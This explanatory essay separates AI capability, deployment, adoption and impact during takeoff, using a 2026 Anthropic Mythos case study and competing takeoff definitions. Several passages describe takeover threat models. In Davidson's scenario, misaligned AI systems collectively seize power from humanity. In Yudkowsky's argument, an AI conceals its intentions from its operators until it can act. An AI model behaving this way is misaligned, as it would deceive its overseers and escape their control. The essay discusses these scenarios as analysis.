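# Capability, deployment, adoption and impact as separate curves in AI takeoff

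## The four curves and the terms used for them

AI takeoff means a period in which artificial intelligence passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and changes the world as it does so. Many researchers expect such a period and others doubt it. Takeoff involves at least four curves: frontier capability (what the best AI systems can do), deployment (which systems somebody has put to work), adoption (how many people use them and how much), and impact (what changes as a result). People who argue about the speed of takeoff often speak as if there were only one curve. Different people control each of the four, and one can rise quickly while another stays flat.

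### One model, from first use to measured effect

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, is an example of how far apart the four curves can be. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. Anthropic had not taken this precaution with any earlier model.

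Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model but declined to sell it to the public. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic therefore gave access only to organisations that look after important software, for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. The programme started with its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

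The public got a model of this class on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff did. This was a later model, Fable 5, introduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some of its abilities were still unavailable to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

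Effects came later still. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 at that severity. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, many reports were still recent, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

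Organisations repairing their own code fixed flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a commercial scanning tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 75, because it covers flaws of every severity and the 75 covers only serious ones. Still, the less capable model led to many repairs because the people who received its findings were free to act on them.

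Writing for the security firm VulnCheck nearly five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic had announced 26,153 findings, and Garrity counted 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not resolve the mismatch. Either number is under 2 per cent of the total, but the total is a poor guide to how much needed fixing because about nine in ten findings had not yet reached a maintainer. Severity was also uncertain. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two grades, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

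In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details that would settle the matter. If Schneier is right, the public already had the best available bug-finder in April, and there was no gap between capability and release for that skill. Anthropic grants that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The case for a gap is stronger for attacks. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks from start to finish.

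### What each curve measures

*Frontier capability* is what the most capable existing AI systems can do when well used, whether or not anyone outside the developer has access to them. The definition includes "when well used" because a model may fail at a task when simply asked to do it but succeed with good tools and instructions.

*Deployment* means putting a model into operational use. It takes two forms. In *internal deployment*, the developer's staff or automated systems use the model for their work. *Release* makes the model available to others, whether to fifty partners or to any paying customer.

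*Adoption* is how many people and organisations use a released model, and how deeply it enters their work.

*Impact* also has two kinds. *Economic impact* is a measurable change that AI causes in output, productivity, prices or employment. *Strategic impact* is a change that AI causes in the power or security of states, companies or AI systems, whether or not output changes. Project Glasswing produced a little of each. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, an economic benefit far too small to appear in any national statistic. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. Repairing the flaw made a great many people safer without increasing anyone's output.

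| Curve | On the vertical axis | Who controls it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Test scores, or the difficulty of the tasks that the best existing system completes | Researchers and engineers at the developers |
| Internal deployment | The ability of the best model that a developer's staff use in their work | The developer's managers |
| Release | The ability of the best model that outsiders can use | The developer's managers, and governments |
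| Adoption | Number of users, or the share of their work that involves AI | Individuals and user organisations |
| Economic impact | Output, productivity, prices, employment | The wider economy; no single actor |
| Strategic impact | Relative power, or exposure to attack | States, companies, and whoever attacks or defends them |

Frontier capability and the two forms of deployment can share a scale. For a given level of skill, one can compare the dates when it first existed, when staff could use it and when the public could, and express the gaps in weeks. Adoption and impact are measured in other units, so the vertical gap between two lines on a combined chart means nothing in itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise assigns each stage its own measure: benchmarks for capabilities, uplift studies (which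 test how much a tool improves people's performance) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage.

A release date can also be misleading, because a model may be released for some uses and not others. Programmers got Fable 5 in June, but anyone who asked it for help with risky security work was in effect still using Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. The public therefore had access to nearly the company's best capabilities for most purposes, but not for those that had made Anthropic hold back.

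Adoption has both breadth and depth, but headline numbers usually measure only breadth. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. It reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures don't measure how much of anyone's work had changed. Narayanan cites some early American figures, now well out of date, in which 40 per cent of adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

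### Who can move a curve, and in which direction

Frontier capability seldom falls, because a system continues to exist unless someone destroys it, but release can drop to zero overnight. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US administration barred all foreign nationals from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, so it restricted internal deployment as well as release. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Schenck's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. For nearly three weeks Anthropic's customers had to use older models, although frontier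 capability had not fallen.

The developer has less control over adoption and impact. It can set a price, as it did when it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, but it cannot make a hospital reorganise its records department around a language model. The patching figures show that much of the impact may depend on people who never chose to use the model. The maintainers of an open-source library had no say in whether Anthropic scanned their code, but the scan improved nobody's security until they wrote a patch and their users installed it.

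### Effects without release

The four curves often follow a rough sequence from capability to deployment, then adoption, then impact. But a developer can use a model that it has not released, and the model's output may matter a great deal outside the developer's organization.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, which referred to the findings on 2 December when it urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of encryption standards based on different mathematics. Both companies moved up the conversion of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They saw no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods. Learning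 of these existing weaknesses was enough to change the plans of a government and two large companies. The models therefore had a strategic impact before they had any outside users and before anyone could have measured their effect on economic output.

Internal use also matters because it can create a *software feedback loop*, in which AI systems help researchers write code, run experiments and design training methods, which yields better AI systems that then help more. The loop requires only internal deployment. Anthropic looked for it in Mythos Preview. The model had improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend would suggest, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI's help with the research. It concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any previous model.

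The loop is one reason people expect a takeoff, and two further terms name milestones along the way. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can readily do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. *Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all of them. Both are levels of capability, so a system can be AGI even if its developer never releases it. *Takeoff* is a looser term. Some writers use it for the climb in ability around and beyond human level, and others for the upheaval that follows. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor question how useful the AGI and superintelligence milestones are. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and suspect that people might not recognise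 AGI even after someone had built it.

### The older sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion

Scholars of technology separated such stages long before AI, usually into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this sequence to AI. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example. Building the next large language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into early adoption by users and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and habits, and they argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed.

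Invention corresponds closely to frontier capability, but innovation and diffusion match the other curves poorly. Innovation means making a product, whereas release means granting access, and either can happen without the other. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a model, and the partners then had to work out how to use it. The instructions and scanning software that they and Anthropic wrote after the release were innovation in the older sense. Diffusion covers both adoption and much of the adjustment that turns adoption into economic impact, so the term cannot easily describe a firm where everyone uses AI but output has not changed.

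The sequence also leaves out internal deployment, in which an inventor uses an invention without releasing it. This omission bears on the main claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which is that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. If deployment includes internal use, most of the evidence above fits that claim. The cryptographic findings are harder to place because they came from testing, which developers normally count as part of development, and a model that passes a test of whether it can break a code has already broken it.

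## How definitions of takeoff speed choose between capability and impact

Takeoff speed is measured by the time between two events, so a definition has to specify a start and an end. These can be levels of AI ability, for a capabilities takeoff, or changes in the outside world, for an impact takeoff. Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be fast because they chose different start and end points.

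### Bostrom's interval and Christiano's test

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Both are levels of ability, so the interval measures capability. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his three speeds as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The group also describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. This describes impact, and Bostrom's durations need not apply to it, since an AI could be superintelligent for some time before it influenced anything.

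Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on economic impact rather than AI capability. A takeoff is slow under this test if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even then, growth would be much faster than it has been recently. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas the latest doubling took about two decades.

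Christiano has used a simple model that shows the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. In it, total output is human output, fixed at 1, plus AI output, which triples every year. When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2, and a year later it is 4, the first doubling within a year. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little human growth would make that a full doubling, so this takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes as AI output rises from 0.5 to 2. The total grew by only half over the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast. Even in the slow case, AI was producing only about 1 per cent as much as humans four years before it matched them.

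Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. Christiano later raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent, with nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) turns the test into a scale by comparing each doubling time with the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that every ratio would be about 2, while Davidson expected a couple of 3s or 4s. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every ratio since has been below 2. The ratio may have exceeded 4 around the agricultural revolution.

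### What AI could automate and what it does automate

Davidson's preferred measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. Working out why a pipe leaks is a cognitive task, even though turning the wrench is not. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020:

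weight of a task = earnings from time spent on that task ÷ earnings from all work

AI can readily *perform* a task, in Davidson's sense, if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes needed to use it, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. It could readily *automate* the task if there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace every human doing it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones, though nobody needs to have used it for email yet. AI *does* automate the task only once organisations have made the changes and handed the work over.

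In Davidson's definitions, "could readily automate" measures capability and "does automate" measures impact. Release and adoption have no categories of their own, so both are part of the difference between "could" and "does". The word "readily" also makes capability depend partly on economics. If a firm would have to spend three years rebuilding its records before a model could do its accounts, the model doesn't count as able to do them, however good it is at accounting. Davidson therefore treats some of what another writer would call slow adoption as missing capability.

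The 20 per cent starting point is admittedly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent the world might already have been transformed. Davidson put world output at about $100 trillion a year and labour's share at half, so a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. AI at the starting point could add that much if organisations used it wherever it was profitable, but it might actually add far less.

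In 2023 Davidson gave a 50 per cent chance that the step from 20 to 100 per cent would take under three years, a 10 per cent chance that it would take under about four months, and a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than ten years. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he wrote the report, published a summary of his reasoning. He guessed that training AI at the 100 per cent level would need 10,000 times as much *effective compute* as training AI at the 20 per cent level. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If humans alone drive progress, it grows roughly threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A more careful treatment of investment raised this estimate to twelve years. Including the help that partly capable AI would give to research and the wider economy cut it to five, and allowing for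 uncertainty in all the inputs brought the median to three.

The model ignored delays between developing an AI and deploying it, so the three years are not a forecast of impact. But much of the speed in Davidson's capability forecast comes from assuming that people put the early systems to work. He described the eight-year case as roughly a world in which people use AI only for demonstrations.

For impact, he guessed that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing over 95 per cent, if the AI is aligned. He expected this to be slower for several reasons. New technologies such as computers and the internet typically take decades to affect economic growth noticeably. Workers and organisations that AI is about to replace will try to block it. People will also hesitate to hand over important decisions, such as government decisions, even with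 strong evidence that the AI is safe, and until they do, human decision-makers will limit how fast anything else can go.

Davidson held this view only weakly. A developer might use its best systems to improve AI, and sell them only when further improvement was no longer worthwhile. Deployment could then be very sudden, and the systems would already be superhuman when customers got them. Such systems might also help overcome the obstacles, for example by honestly persuading regulators that they could cure diseases. His view already excluded AI research, where he expected impact to follow capability closely.

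If AI is misaligned, Davidson expected impact to rise faster than capability instead. At first, human decisions about deployment would limit AI's impact. Then misaligned systems would collectively realise that they could take power from humanity, and they would try. Their abilities may have grown gradually for years, but their impact would jump because human decisions no longer limited it. In the extreme case, regulation would keep AI's economic impact near zero until then.

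He also estimated a 15 per cent or so chance that economic impact would give little warning, with AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to automating about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. He thought AI would have to be capable of more than 60 per cent of these tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it was that dangerous. His estimate therefore mostly reflects the chance of a short capabilities takeoff, long delays in deployment, or both.

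These forecasts are now more than three years old, and some of their assumptions look wrong. Davidson's central scenario had investors recognising AI's potential in about 2034, roughly a decade later than they did. His median also assumed that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^36 operations. If it took 10^31 instead, he gave a 70 per cent chance of a capabilities takeoff of under three years and a 40 per cent chance of one under a year. If AGI proves easier to build than he thought, his reasoning implies that the three-year estimate should shrink, but the ten-year estimate would not necessarily shrink too, because it depends more on institutions and habits.

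Whether AI "does automate" research is also hard to measure, even within AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks, the main data available, may not reflect how much AI research is actually automated. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

### Physical technology and dated milestones

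Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, considers AGI and superintelligence too hard to define to serve as end points, and instead measures takeoff by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft over the past 20 years. Cotra then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in those fields. The speed of takeoff is the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that would then happen in one calendar year.

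On the fast view, AI improves itself through software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and the resulting system then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI, so factories and laboratories change visibly in the meantime. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of science being automated. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect neither. They may believe that AGI is close, but they expect it to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep progress from stalling.

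Cotra measures impact through progress in physical technology because it shows how the takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies better than a graph of AI's abilities would. In the fast scenario, those abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. Christiano measures a different kind of impact, the effect on world output. A better battery counts as progress under Cotra's measure once engineers can make it, but it may be years before enough people buy it to affect world output. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a measure similar to Cotra's when it describes AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years.

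Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecasting scenario, would rather drop the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. Larsen calls Christiano's threshold arbitrary and objects that the terms carry assumptions nobody has argued for, such as that the public will be alert or alignment will be easier in a slow takeoff. Larsen wants forecasters to give dates for milestones instead, or the expected time between two of them. Larsen's example milestones are the automation of coding, of all AI research and of roughly the whole economy, and a thousandfold increase in the Earth's energy output.

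Dates are easier to check than adjectives, but they don't remove the ambiguity between capability and impact. Larsen calls all four examples capability milestones, yet one of them, a thousandfold increase in energy output, would require building an enormous number of power plants. "Automating the economy" could mean that AI is able to do the work or that it is doing it, and the two dates might be a decade apart. One reply to Larsen objects that a list of dates would draw attention away from the reasons AI safety researchers have disagreed for about ten years over whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps.

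### One timeline under each definition

An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. At the start of 2030, AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and a year later all of them. By the middle of 2031, one developer has a superintelligent system. Governments permit it for a few uses at a time, and most firms are slow to reorganise. AI is actually doing 20 per cent of tasks by 2034 and 95 per cent by 2044. Physical technology advances at twice the old pace in the early 2030s and at fifty times the old pace by 2045. World output grows at about 3 per cent a year until 2038, doubles between 2038 and 2042, and first doubles within a year in 2045.

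| Definition | Curve | What happens in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Capability | Six months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Davidson, capabilities takeoff | Capability | One year from 20 to 100 per cent | Fast; he gave about 25 per cent to under a year |
| Davidson, impact takeoff | Impact | Ten years from 20 to 95 per cent | About what he expected |
| Christiano | Economic impact | A four-year doubling precedes the first one-year doubling | Slow |
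| Cotra | Impact on physical technology | More than a decade from automated science to extreme progress | Slower than Cotra's "slow" view |
| Larsen | Depends on the milestone | A list of dates | None |

A safety researcher in this world would have had one year to study systems somewhat weaker than AGI, while an accountant might have kept a job for another decade. Davidson thinks the speed of impact is probably the more important question, but he forecasts capability because fewer factors influence it.

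### The dispute over world output

Christiano chose output because he regards it as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. He argues that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits. A country seeking military power has the same incentive to use the weaker system first. People usually build a crude version of a technology before a good one, and Christiano thinks a crude AGI would have almost as large an effect as a good one. He accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the historical pattern.

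Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, rejected most of this in a written debate with Christiano in September 2021. He predicted that economic growth would stay close to normal until an AI killed everyone almost at once. There would be no four-year doubling of output first, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. But nobody could have learned anything about the AI's growing abilities from output.

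Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain but have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Some thresholds also depend on the AI's situation rather than its design. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its intentions from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting.

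He also thought that regulation would keep the weaker systems out of the economy. In his view, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would gain little. The company whose AI ends the world might have been able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it.

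Christiano replied that much growth could come from factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments might forbid these, but found it improbable that the whole world would. He also asked why, if weak prototypes could lead directly to enormous effects, there were so few examples of this in industries with heavy investment. He did allow one way that adoption alone could make a takeoff abrupt. If people refused, for unrelated reasons, to use AI in AI research and then one day became willing, he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely.

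A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the question. Yudkowsky argued that world output is smooth because it adds up many activities, each of which depends on others. Improving one step in production does little if the next step stays slow. Cotra answered that huge gains could come from industries that face little regulation and don't deal with the public, such as manufacturing, logistics, and research on hardware and software. Christiano added that nobody expected explosive growth to begin in housing and health care, Yudkowsky's usual examples.

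Yudkowsky then made a partial concession. Suppose computing hardware production is 2.5 per cent of the world economy and quadruples. Total output rises by less than 10 per cent, far too little to pass Christiano's test, but the world has four times as much new computing power for AI. Yudkowsky said this would look much more like part of the rapid self-improvement he feared. A small rise in total output can therefore matter a great deal if it is concentrated in the industry that makes AI more capable.

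Bottlenecks can also hide a large change in capability. Suppose people buy a fixed basket of goods for $100. If AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper, the total falls to $55. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the total falls to just over $50. The further thousandfold improvement cuts the total by only about 9 per cent, because people still pay full price for the other half. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. He therefore treats output as a lagging indicator that may change little until long after dangerous capabilities exist. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly objects that the point of no return may come before growth accelerates.

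A post titled *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers a world in which governments block AI in housing and medicine. Strong AI tools could exist there for a long time without making everybody rich, and people could still use them for safety research. That world might never have a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though its inhabitants would have had years to prepare. It is also a mistake to infer a sudden jump in capability from a weak effect on the economy. In a discussion of Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI*, one reader pointed out that a weak effect is evidence against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, but not against slow growth in capability.

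Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like the start of Christiano's scenario if AI clearly caused it and it was not a recovery from a pandemic. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the world ended, and they did not settle the terms. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky's view led to few distinctive predictions about money, because an AI able to end the world might still earn little if rules and inertia kept it out of the market.

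Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano might not disagree much about the technology itself. Yudkowsky had said that AI could take two hours or a couple of years to go from below human level to above it, and Christiano expected roughly a couple of years. Much of their dispute was over how much the world would already have changed because of earlier systems. Christiano partly disagreed with Cotra because he ruled out two hours. He thought an AI that could improve itself explosively in two hours would come years after one that needed two years to do the same.

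He has since accepted that his test may not give a single answer. Some plausible measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on the value assigned to AI research compared with other intellectual work.

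## How to measure the distance between two curves

One can measure the distance between two curves as a *lag* or a *gap*. A lag is the horizontal distance, the time between the upper curve reaching a level and the lower curve reaching it. A gap is the vertical distance, how far apart the curves are on a given date. Suppose the best AI systems can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the systems in ordinary use can do 4-hour tasks. The gap is 12 hours, or a ratio of 4. If the best systems first managed 4-hour tasks a year ago, the lag is a year.

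The gap between adoption and the curve above it depends on how fast both are rising, so it can grow even while adoption is speeding up. A growing gap therefore doesn't show that adoption is slowing, though people often treat it as evidence that it is.

### What a fixed lag does to the gap

Suppose frontier capability grows exponentially at rate g, so that its level at time t is C(t) = C₀e^(gt). Suppose also that the systems in use always match the frontier of a time L earlier. Their level is C₀e^(g(t − L)), and dividing the first by the second gives:

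ratio = e^(gL)

The ratio stays constant as long as g and L do, because the date cancels out. The absolute gap is C(t) × (1 − e^(−gL)), a fixed fraction of capability, so it grows at the same rate. If capability doubles every d months, the ratio also equals 2^(L/d).

If capability doubles every 6 months and users lag the frontier by 12 months, users are two doublings behind, and the ratio of the frontier's level to theirs is 4. If the frontier is at 16 hours and users are at 4, the gap is 12 hours. A year later the levels are 64 and 16, and the gap is 48 hours. The lines spread apart on an ordinary chart, as if users were falling further behind, but they are parallel on a logarithmic chart, where every doubling has the same height.

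If capability starts doubling every 3 months instead of every 6, and the lag stays at 12 months, users end up four doublings behind and the ratio rises from 4 to 16. Doubling the growth rate squares the ratio. The change takes a year, because until then users are still receiving systems from the slower period. After six months the ratio is 8. Over the full year, frontier capability grows sixteenfold while the capability of systems in use grows only fourfold, even though adoption has not slowed.

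| Case | Capability doubles every | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 months | 12 months | 4 |
| Capability speeds up, lag unchanged | 3 months | 12 months | 16 |
| Capability speeds up, adoption quicker | 3 months | 9 months | 8 |
| Capability speeds up, adoption twice as quick | 3 months | 6 months | 4 |
| Capability slows down, adoption slower | 12 months | 18 months | 2.8 |

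In the third case, users get each level of capability three months sooner than before, but the ratio has doubled. In the last case, they wait six months longer, but the ratio has fallen.

Growth in capability has sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. With a 12-month lag, the ratio equals one year's growth, so this acceleration alone would raise it from 3 to 10. The increase is smaller for shorter lags. The fifteen-week release lag for Mythos-class models would correspond to a ratio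 of about 1.4 at the old pace and 1.9 at the new one.

### Working back from a gap to a lag

The formula can also be solved for the lag, L = ln(ratio) ÷ g, so the same ratio means a longer lag when growth is slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on METR's benchmark with the length of task that models complete in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A ratio of 33 is a lag of about 18 months if horizons grow tenfold a year, and more than three years if they grow threefold.

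Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. The lag could be lengthening, but even with a constant lag, the trailing curve grows more slowly than the leading one for a while after the leading one accelerates. Four months is too short to tell which is happening. Naam's ratio compares the same models on tidy benchmark problems and messy internal research, so it has little to do with adoption. Its benchmark horizons are also estimated from scores on another index.

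A lag that has already ended is easier to measure than one still running. The right records show how long ago the frontier was at the level users have reached today. We can only forecast how long users will take to reach today's frontier, and the two numbers are equal only if the lag is constant.

These forecasts are sensitive to wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The gap is 69 years, down from 104 in the previous survey. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions, so the gap may mostly reflect how differently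 people answer questions about tasks and questions about occupations.

### What each unit hides

The ratio e^(gL) applies only to curves that share a unit, so it cannot compare capability with adoption or economic impact.

Task length is the most intuitive unit for capability, but equal multiples of it are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The lag between two curves is a safer measure than their ratio, because converting task length to difficulty would not change the date on which either curve passed a given level.

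Task length also leaves out much of what makes work useful to an employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index.

Counting users shows how many people or firms use AI, but not how much they use it. The share using AI cannot exceed 100 per cent, and such shares usually follow an S-shaped logistic curve. If 60 per cent of firms already use AI, that share cannot double, however fast capability grows.

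*Spending* reflects some of this depth but mixes quantity with price. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If prices fell at that rate, a firm could triple its use of AI in a year without spending more. AI laboratories' revenue has the same problem. AI's *share of output* can even fall as use grows, if prices fall faster. It also omits benefits that people get for free.

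### Capability in late 2026

METR's time horizons rose from about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's hard tasks. At tenfold growth a year, that interval covers about 13 months of progress, so it is too wide to distinguish a three-month lag from a one-year lag.

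The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor would not change the ratios or the lags between models.

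Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has separately estimated that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as the historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If progress has doubled in speed and Anthropic's customers stay a fixed time behind, the ratio of its best systems' capability to theirs will approach the square of its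 old value.

### Adoption by firms and individuals

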